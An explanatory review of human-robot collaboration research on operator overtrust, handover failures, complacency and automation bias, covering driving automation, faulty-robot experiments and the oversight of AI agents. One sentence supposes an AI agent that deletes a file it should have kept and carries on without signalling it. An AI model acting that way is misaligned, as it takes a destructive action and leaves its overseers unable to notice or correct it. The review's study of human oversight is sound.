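# What human-robot collaboration research learned about operator overtrust and handover failures

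## The settings and the basic terms

Human-robot collaboration is the study and design of work that people and machines do together. Much of the research concerns an arrangement in which the machine does most of the task and a person stands by to correct it or take over. A crash in Texas shows how this can fail. On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 74.7 miles per hour, with its hands-free system, BlueCruise, steering and holding the speed. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that there was a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

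The Ford driver's last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The car's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford chose that limit because at high speed the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. The driver was therefore relying on the car to handle a situation that Ford had left to him, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit.

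Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's expectation that a machine will do what they need in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behavior of letting the machine act, or accepting its output, without stepping in. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's real reliability or the stakes justify.

### Four settings, four jobs

A person with paralysed hands may steer a robot arm with a joystick. The arm has more joints than the joystick has directions, so moving it one joint at a time is slow and tiring. In shared autonomy, software estimates which object the person is reaching for and adds its own motion to theirs. A rule called arbitration sets how much weight the person's command and the software's motion each get. Throughout, the person has to point the arm roughly the right way, watch whether it heads for the cup or the plate beside it, and steer against the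 software if it has picked the wrong one.

Factory work with a cobot is more intermittent. A cobot, or collaborative robot, shares a workspace with people without the fence that surrounds a conventional industrial robot. It might hold a panel while a worker fastens it, or pass the worker the next part. The worker usually has their own task and would get little of it done if they watched the robot's every movement, so they attend to it mainly when the two need to work together. They need to be in the right place with a hand ready at that moment, and otherwise to keep clear and notice if the arm does something unexpected.

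In automated driving, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver may go an hour without having to steer or brake, then have only a few seconds to take over. Depending on the system, the driver must either watch the road the whole time or stay ready to resume driving on request.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug, and the agent then searches the code, edits several files and runs the tests. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users as doing several jobs at once. While pursuing their own goal with the agent's help, they also approve its actions, check its choices, judge whether each step is safe and try to foresee its consequences. They would have to read material including the agent's written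 reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and the content it produces, and the agent generates all this faster than anyone can properly review it.

An agent that has paused for permission can wait while its user thinks, unlike a car travelling at 70 mph. The extra time should make the user's job easier, but Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve one prompt after another until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.

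### Who watches the road, and who steps in

SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, under all conditions that a human driver could manage). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for human supervision. At all three, the car handles both steering and speed, within limits such as certain roads or weather. The levels differ in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning who acts when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

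| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Role of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The person | The person, immediately | Driver, supervising throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The person, when the car issues a request | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | Passenger |

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so it can recognise and respond to only some events on the road, and the driver has to notice and respond to the rest. SAE International (2021) states the driver's duty in its one-page chart of the levels: "You must constantly supervise these support features."

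At Level 3 the person may stop watching, but they must stay receptive. Suppose a car driving itself through a traffic jam reaches a crash scene where emergency crews are sending traffic to the exit. The car issues a request to intervene, and the person becomes the driver again. The design must allow enough time for this. The person must also respond to some failures even when the car issues no request, such as a broken suspension part, if the failure is evident to someone in the car.

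Level 4 removes that duty. If the motorway is about to end and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car stops safely on its own. It may still alert the person that it is time to drive, but safety doesn't depend on the person responding.

These levels describe what a feature's design expects of people, not what people actually do. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint edition from SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. An undated plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, condenses the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The levels therefore establish whose job it was to see the stopped Honda, but they don't help predict whether that person would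 see it.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) criticize the scheme on other grounds. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, they examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a gap between the clarity the standard offers and what these groups understand. They want the scheme revised but concede that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

### Two meanings of "handover"

Engineers who study cars and engineers who study robot arms use "handover" to mean different things. In a control handover, control over a task passes between machine and person, as when a driver takes back the wheel. In an object handover, a physical object passes between them, as when a robot holds out a screwdriver and a worker takes it. Either can fail because of bad timing, as when a gripper opens too early and drops the screwdriver, or a driver takes the wheel too late and hits an obstacle. But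 a worker can repeatedly take tools from a robot without ever taking over its task, and findings about grip and reach are of little use for understanding drivers.

Some control handovers begin with a takeover request, a signal from the machine that the person must resume control. SAE International calls the Level 3 version a "request to intervene". The time budget is the interval between the request and the point at which the machine can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first deliberate control action. An announced handover goes well only if the takeover time is within the time budget and the action is the right one.

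Other handovers begin with a silent failure, one that the machine does not signal. The person has to notice the problem before they can start to solve it. The San Antonio car met a kind of object that its cruise control ignores at that speed, and it kept going. A robot arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup also fails silently, as does an AI agent that deletes a file it should have kept and carries on.

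A warning does not by itself give the driver time to respond. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, from ISO and SAE International, gives the example of a lane-keeping feature that loses a camera. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has no time to prepare. By contrast, a Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor issues a takeover request and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. The document also reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions, which excludes momentary lapses in Level 1 and 2 features caused by design limits. This distinction is useful to an engineer looking for a defect, but a driver who has to brake faces the same problem whether a sensor has broken or was never good enough. The term "silent failure" covers both cases.

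### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers have long asked why people do badly at a job that consists of stepping in. The best-known answer is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about process industries, where control-room operators oversee a plant that runs largely on automatic control. The paper also includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that often includes handling abnormal conditions, which are rare and hard. Otherwise, the operator monitors the automatic system and, if it is not working, takes over or calls somebody more experienced.

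Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. When the readings swing, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was wrong. They are also taking over because something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

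Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge worried particularly about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and could rely on that experience, but their successors would never acquire it.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that picture, a state that later researchers call being out of the loop, and if they must act quickly, they act on very little information. The several seconds allowed by a Level 3 takeover request are short by comparison, although the comparison is rough because a road is easier to read at a glance than a chemical plant. Still, Bainbridge advised against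 relying on people to handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. She recommended building a reliable automatic response or, if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, not building the process.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

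Bainbridge's most radical point is that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The capability gap is the amount by which a machine exceeds its supervisor in speed, volume of work or competence, and it is much wider for some AI agents than it was for the control computers of 1983.

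The paper ends its discussion of training with "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Bainbridge argued all this without running an experiment of her own. She cites studies for the difference between novice and experienced operators and for the limits of vigilance, but asserts without citing evidence that unused manual skills deteriorate. Some of the research she reviewed counts against her argument. In one cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot than without, although for a single control task people did better by hand. In another study, pilots reported planning more under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think.

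The argument also fits some of the four settings better than others. The person with the joystick is still partly in control and gets some practice with every reach, and a cobot's co-worker keeps using their own hands. Drivers at Levels 2 and 3 and users of AI agents are closer to the plant operator. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony directly to users of AI agents, and add that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop the expertise that oversight requires.

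Later experimenters tested the argument, though some parts were much easier to test than others. Researchers can find out in a laboratory in an afternoon whether attention drops, but to find out whether operators lose skill over years of watching, they have to follow the same people for that long.

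## What overtrust is, and the experiments with faulty robots

Calling a supervisor too trusting implies some idea of how much trust the machine deserves. That judgment is hard to make, partly because trust is a state of mind and experimenters mostly see behavior, and partly because a person may have good reasons for leaving a machine alone.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many researchers on automation and robots take their definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). In the literature Lee and See reviewed, some writers used "trust" to mean an expectation, others a willingness to take a risk, and others the resulting state of vulnerability. Lee and See chose the first meaning and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose.

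They place this attitude in a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behavior at the end of the chain, so trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe work suggesting that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise work by hand. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with a more highly automated system.

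In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the usual names to two errors people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation when it is unfit for the job, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, but a person can also misuse a machine they don't trust, for instance if an employer insists on it.

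Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a robot arm that drops one part in ten about as much as one that drops one in ten thousand has poor resolution, and their trust in at least one of the arms is poorly calibrated.

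Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust had high functional specificity would trust BlueCruise to hold the lane without also trusting it to brake for a stopped car on the motorway. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust in the braking would fall once the car was going too fast for its cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles.

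A worker whose trust in a robot is well calibrated on average can still overtrust it where doing so causes harm. Suppose a robot sorts ordinary parts correctly 99% of the time but odd-shaped parts only half the time, and one part in ten is odd-shaped. Overall, it is right about 94% of the time. A worker who expects 94% accuracy for every part is right about the average, but slightly too wary of the robot with ordinary parts and far too trusting with odd-shaped ones, which cause most of the errors.

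Lee and See distinguish trust based on what a machine has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). The scheme is plausible, but Lewis and colleagues note that the support for process and purpose comes mostly from correlations between questionnaire answers and use. Still, it helps make sense of some odd behavior in the experiments below.

### When a check is worth making

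In a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard described overtrust as misunderstanding a risk because the person underestimates how likely the robot is to fail, how serious a failure would be, or both. On this view, someone who knows a machine's exact failure rate can still overtrust it by underestimating the consequences of failure. In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish overtrust, in which a person actively assumes that the machine can do more than it can, from complacency, in which the person has stopped paying attention. Participants in the workshop that led to the paper found it hard to agree on exact conditions for overtrust.

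The chance and the cost of failure also determine whether checking a machine's work is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the machine fails on a given job, *d* the probability that a check detects the failure in time, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of one check. A check saves *p × d × L* on average, so it pays when

*p × d × L > c*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *c / (d × L)*.

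If a check costs $1, a failure costs $10,000 and the checker catches 80% of failures, checking pays when the machine fails more often than once in 8,000 jobs. If it fails once in 2,000, each check saves $4 on average. If it fails once in 20,000, each check saves only 40 cents, and the worker's time would be better spent on something else.

Now suppose the checker catches only 10% of failures. The threshold rises to one failure in 1,000, so the machine that fails once in 2,000 is no longer worth checking. Its failures still cost $5 a job on average, but a check now saves only 50 cents of that. People who are bad at spotting failures should therefore look less often, even though the machine is no safer than before. The money would be better spent on a check that works, or on a different machine.

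Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who rarely looks at a very reliable machine may be acting rationally, even if its one failure in years happens while they are looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. An investigator has to work out what the failure rate and the stakes were beforehand, how much time and attention checking took, and whether a sensible person would have looked more often.

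In a car the answer is often clear. Glancing at the road every few seconds easily passes the test, because a glance takes very little effort, *L* includes other people's lives, and in San Antonio the stopped Honda was in plain view for about 12 seconds. But a Level 2 system requires the driver to watch continuously for hours, which takes much more effort than one glance.

The rule treats *p* as known, but operators mostly have to guess it from a run of successes. If failures occur at random, an operator would need about 24,000 jobs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 8,000. Few people have that much experience with a machine, and fewer still have it under all the conditions in which the machine will be used.

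Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, built an experiment around this kind of guess. They asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a safari trip without phone access and a dull drive to a village, where they could check that the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The robot worked until the fourth week, and by then participants trusted it more and checked on it less often. It then failed three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little lasting effect on trust compared with participants' own experience.

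Three weeks without a failure are weak evidence that a robot is reliable, because a robot that fails on one day in ten still has about an 11% chance of working for all 21 days. But some people who skipped the check may not have overtrusted the robot, since checking meant losing a day of safari and the cat was imaginary. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that they use a person's decision to rely on the robot as a stand-in for trust, and that other things influence that decision.

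A check can also be useful beyond catching a failure, because the operator learns something about *p* and, in Bainbridge's terms, stays in touch with the process. The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. Someone who knows the risk and doesn't care will check too little, but this is not overtrust. To count as overtrust, a person must have relied on the machine when a check would have been worthwhile, and must have done so because they misjudged the chance of failure or its consequences. The experiments with faulty robots mostly establish the reliance, but the reason for it is much harder to establish.

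### Following a robot out of a burning building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the best-known of these experiments. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, driven by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. The volunteers then closed the conference room door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

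Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was there, lit up in red and pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in by had exit signs over it.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues then tested worse failures on smaller groups. Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers for the whole study, so at most 16 took part in these variations. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but some participants still followed it in the emergency. In another, it pointed to a dark room, blocked by furniture and with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave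 the way they had come in. According to the Communications of the ACM column, co-written by two of the study's researchers, 95% of participants either followed the robot or stood beside it.

Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. In Lee and See's terms, they gave more weight to the robot's purpose, which was written on its side, than to the performance they had just seen. If they meant what they said, they had underestimated *p* and so overtrusted the robot.

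The researchers themselves suggested other explanations for the result, which the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have known they were in no real danger, may have been polite, or may have thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. For a volunteer who realized the danger wasn't real, *L* was zero and following the robot carried no risk. The main experiment is also hard to interpret because the smoke was in the hallway by which people had come in, so choosing an exit at the back was not obviously foolish, even with an unreliable robot pointing to it. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because it offered no visible escape, but very few people faced it.

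### Orange juice in the plant

Maha Salem's group at the University of Hertfordshire set their experiment in an ordinary home rather than an emergency. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), forty people aged 19 to 60 came to a house one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received them. For some participants the robot carried out their choices and moved smoothly, while for others it carried out the wrong choice and occasionally drove off in the wrong direction. The group's *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015) describes the set-up in more detail.

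The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the participant the password to the friend's account.

Participants who had interacted with the faulty robot rated it significantly less trustworthy than others rated the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Researchers needed both the questionnaire and the count of completed requests to see that people had noticed the faults without becoming much more cautious.

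Salem and colleagues found, however, that compliance depended significantly on the kind of request, for instance on whether its effects could be undone. Participants seem to have given some weight to *L* even though they ignored the evidence about *p*.

The participants' written explanations suggest that much of this behaviour may not have been trust. In 26 of the 40 cases, Salem and colleagues found what they call "autopilot mode", in which people took orders without questioning them. Eight participants referred to being in an experiment or said that they would not normally act this way, and the true number may be higher because nobody had asked about it directly. Six expressed regret. A few mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

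Salem and colleagues doubt that a laboratory study can avoid this problem. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a study that puts people in real danger, and participants who know a university is running the study will probably feel safe whatever happens. The letters and the plant also belonged to someone else, so participants had little to lose by obeying the robot.

### A robot at the dormitory door

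One way to remove the experimenter's authority is to test people who don't know they are being studied. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, outside two Harvard dormitories with locked entrances and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who followed people inside. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials, and in some trials the robot asked to be let out instead.

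Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When Booth and colleagues put a box of cookies on top and branded the robot as belonging to an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 individuals admitted it. The disguise multiplied the odds of getting in by almost seven, after adjusting for whether people came alone or in groups. As with the evacuation robot's lettering, a visible purpose greatly affected how people responded, and an intruder could fake that purpose with little more than a plastic box and some cookies.

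Booth and colleagues also compared the robot asking to enter with the robot asking to leave, reasoning that people worried about security would be more willing to help it leave. Four of 10 individuals (40%) let it out, compared with 19% who let it in. Because the difference was not statistically significant, they concluded that people were equally likely to help it enter or leave. But there were too few trials to establish that the two rates are equal.

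In 15 trials people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. This is the study's most quoted result, but many of these remarks may have come from the interviews afterwards. Booth and colleagues report that the interviewer asked people who had helped what concerns they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. People are more likely to mention a bomb in answer to the first question. The apparent link between fearing a bomb and helping was also not statistically significant.

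Still, if even a few of these people seriously suspected a bomb, the cost-of-checking rule implies that they should have checked. If one such robot in a million carried a bomb that would do $100 million of harm, and a security guard would recognise half of the bombs, calling the guard would be worth $50 on average, which is a lot for two minutes' trouble. So people can be right that a robot is almost certainly harmless and still be wrong to let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed somebody else would deal with the problem, since each building had a guard on duty.

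None of the participants had met an experimenter beforehand, so the wish to please a researcher cannot explain the result. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but people hold doors for other people too. The paper cites a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts in 1999. The study had no human stranger at the same dormitory door for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from trust in robots and how much from manners. Novelty also played a part, as one woman admitted that she let the cookie robot in only so that she could share the video.

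### Mazes with something at stake

People in the smoke-filled building may have followed the robot because people generally overlook a robot's mistakes. If so, they should overlook them in other settings too. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, tested this in virtual mazes, with online participants and no experimenter in the room. Each person went through two mazes and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. A good robot led them to the exit within about 30 seconds. A bad one either took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds.

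In one experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to $1 in each round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, 129 people read that they were in an emergency and would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table gives the percentage-point changes from the first round to the second among people who used the robot in the first.

| Experiment and robot | Said they trusted the robot | Chose to use the robot |
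|---|---|---|
| Bonus, bad robot | Down 53 | Down 30 |
| Bonus, good robot | Down 4 | Down 17 |
| Emergency, bad robot | Down 53 | Down 50 |
| Emergency, good robot | Up 3 | Down 3 |

A single failure cut trust by the same amount in both experiments, but reliance fell only in the imagined emergency. In the bonus experiment, 42 of the 60 people who had used a bad robot went back to it, and 20 of those 42 did not report trusting it. Many were curious. Others thought it might do better this time, or that any help was better than none. In a study that recorded only behavior, all 42 would count as overtrusting the robot, which would be a mistake for nearly half of them.

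Participants answered the second survey after they had finished the second maze, by which time anyone who had gone back to a bad robot had seen it fail again. They were asked how much they had trusted the robot when they made the choice, but the second failure may well have changed how they remembered it. This could explain some of the gap between reported trust and use.

The maze results weaken the explanation that people followed the evacuation robot simply because they felt no danger. Maze players were in no danger either, and about half of them stopped using the robot after it made one mistake. But they were trying to win, while a volunteer who believed the smoke was fake had nothing to win or lose.

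The two situations differed in other ways. In the maze, the robot had failed at the same task people were about to need it for. In the building, it had failed while looking for a meeting room, and a volunteer might reasonably have thought that it could still know where the fire exits were. People in the maze were also asked directly to choose before each round, while volunteers in the building had to decide during an alarm. Robinette's team wrote that the only way they found to stop people following the robot in the building was to have it make errors during the emergency itself, and even then some people followed it.

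These results suggest that people trust a robot less after it makes mistakes when the mistakes are recent and clearly relevant, and ignoring them would have bad consequences. Some of the 26 evacuees probably overtrusted the robot, and others were probably doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The study doesn't show how many were in each group.

### How far performance moves trust

A robot's performance has a moderate association with people's trust in it. Peter Hancock and colleagues pooled 11 articles on human-robot trust in a meta-analysis. Robinette and colleagues report that performance had the strongest association with trust of the factors examined, with a correlation of 0.34. This means that about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared) is associated with performance, much less than if trust closely followed reliability. The rest must come from other sources, such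 as the person, the situation and measurement error.

The measurement errors may be large. Lewis and colleagues complain that most researchers write their own short questionnaires, which look reasonable but have not been tested the way psychologists test measures of trust between people. They name three scales that were developed systematically. Some critics go further and regard trust in automation as a "folk model" that no experiment could refute.

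Survey questions about a person's general tendency to trust machines have a mixed record of predicting overtrust. In the dormitory study, people's trust in autonomous systems correlated at 0.38 with helping the robot. But in an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of an automated system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. An employer who used that scale to choose supervisors might therefore have picked the people who were worse at detecting failures. Lee and See suspect that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

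The timing of a failure also affects trust, though researchers disagree about how. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues took 154 people through an interactive storyboard and found that a robot's errors damaged trust more when they came at the start and had severe consequences. Lewis and colleagues cite some evidence that only the most recent experiences affect trust. They also describe an experiment with a continuing fault in which trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the fault remained.

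Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Munjal Desai and colleagues had people rate their trust while they were operating a robot. Ratings from the end of a run masked the loss of trust that early drops in reliability had caused. By the same reasoning, operators' reports at the end of a shift are a poor guide to how much they trusted the machine an hour earlier.

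Desai's participants were also more like the supervisors of cars and factory robots than evacuees are. They could switch off the robot's autonomous mode and drive it themselves, whereas people following a guide robot can only follow it or walk away. According to Robinette and colleagues' summary of Desai's experiments, operators typically stopped using the autonomous mode when the robot performed badly. These operators could see the robot's errors as they happened and could respond by taking over. A supervisor whose machine has not failed for months has no recent errors to judge it by.

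## Why monitoring declines as machines become more reliable

Supervisors miss a machine's failures for several different reasons, which researchers often group under the word "complacency". Lewis and colleagues note that writers on automation use it interchangeably for relying on a machine too much, failing to monitor it and lacking vigilance. These problems need different remedies. For example, a rest break may help someone who has stared at a screen for an hour, but it does nothing for someone who believes a wrong diagnosis.

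### Four ways to miss a failure

The longer people keep watch for a signal, the more likely they are to miss it, even when there is no automation to trust. This is called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps and report when it occasionally made a double jump. After the first half hour they missed more of the double jumps, although the task had not changed. Psychologists still disagree about whether this happens because sustained attention drains a limited mental resource or because a dull task lets the mind wander.

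Complacency can reduce monitoring even when an operator isn't tired. An operator with several jobs has to divide their attention, and tends to take it away from the job that seems to need it least. A worker ten minutes into a shift, busy and wide awake, may never check the robot arm behind them because it has not dropped a part in weeks. If a dropped part would do little harm, not checking may be sensible, and then it isn't complacency.

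Lewis and colleagues describe automation bias as a tendency to give an automated decision aid more authority than other sources of advice, such as another person. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review of experiments, illustrates the resulting errors with a luggage scanner. In an omission error, the scanner fails to flag a weapon and the screener lets the bag through. In a commission error, it flags a weapon that isn't there and the screener acts on the false alarm. The review also cites commission errors by people using software that helps them prescribe drugs. Someone who prescribes the wrong drug on a program's advice may be rested, looking at the screen and fully in charge of the decision.

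A person who is out of the loop may know that the machine has stopped working and still not understand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots knew that they now had to fly the plane, but they did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots also had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, so the crash is not purely an example of being out of the loop.

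In a 1995 laboratory experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied situation awareness, Endsley's term for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. In some conditions the program only gave advice, and in others it made the decisions itself. When it failed, people who had been working under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been doing the task by hand. They could still report the basic facts of the situation but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. So they had been watching, but had lost the understanding that comes from working out a decision oneself. The loss was smaller when the person and the program had shared the decision.

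Outside the laboratory, automation bias and complacency are often hard to tell apart. Readers of mammograms sometimes miss a cancer that a computer aid has failed to mark. They may be treating the missing mark as evidence that the tissue is healthy, which is automation bias, or they may be searching the unmarked areas less carefully, which is closer to complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

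### The 1993 reliability experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they manually kept a drifting marker on target and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. An automatic routine watched a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions, but it missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

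The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People with the variable routine caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant routine caught about 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

A vigilance decrement cannot explain this gap, because both groups had been monitoring for the same length of time. In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so participants only had to watch the gauges. Detection was then very good and did not depend on whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

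The most likely explanation is that checking the gauges in the main experiment took attention away from the other tasks, which it couldn't do when the gauges were the only task. Participants who checked them let the marker drift or a tank run low and saw the result immediately, while checking helped only when the routine had missed something. With the variable routine, every second ten-minute period brought a run of misses, which gave people a new reason to look. With the constant routine, the miss rate stayed the same, and people seem to have gradually looked less.

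The experiment tested the effect of consistent performance, which is slightly different from reliability, though people often cite it as proof that operators stop watching reliable machines. The participants with constant automation included people whose routine missed 44% of all malfunctions, but each person's routine performed the same way throughout. Their poor detection is harder to excuse as a rational saving of effort, since a routine that misses so many malfunctions is well worth checking. However, Parasuraman and colleagues did not work out how often an ideal operator would have looked, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shortfall was complacency.

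Overreliance on a machine's advice, unlike complacency, may not require competing tasks. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* notes that researchers long associated overreliance with multitasking, but have since found it in people with a single task, including the mammogram readers. Following the advice saves the effort of thinking the case through, which is a benefit even to someone with nothing else to do.

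### When failures almost never happen

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly within each half-hour session, a rate few employers would accept. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied automation closer in reliability to real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems, and the researchers examined the effects of reliability, monitoring complexity, trust and experience with the system. Bailey's 2004 dissertation on the same subject, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that when a system is highly reliable, a more complex task and long experience may severely impair an operator's ability to notice unanticipated states.

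Experience with a machine that nearly always works can make an operator worse at supervising it, because most checks find nothing. The operator learns from each of these checks that it was unnecessary, and gets almost no practice at recognising a failure.

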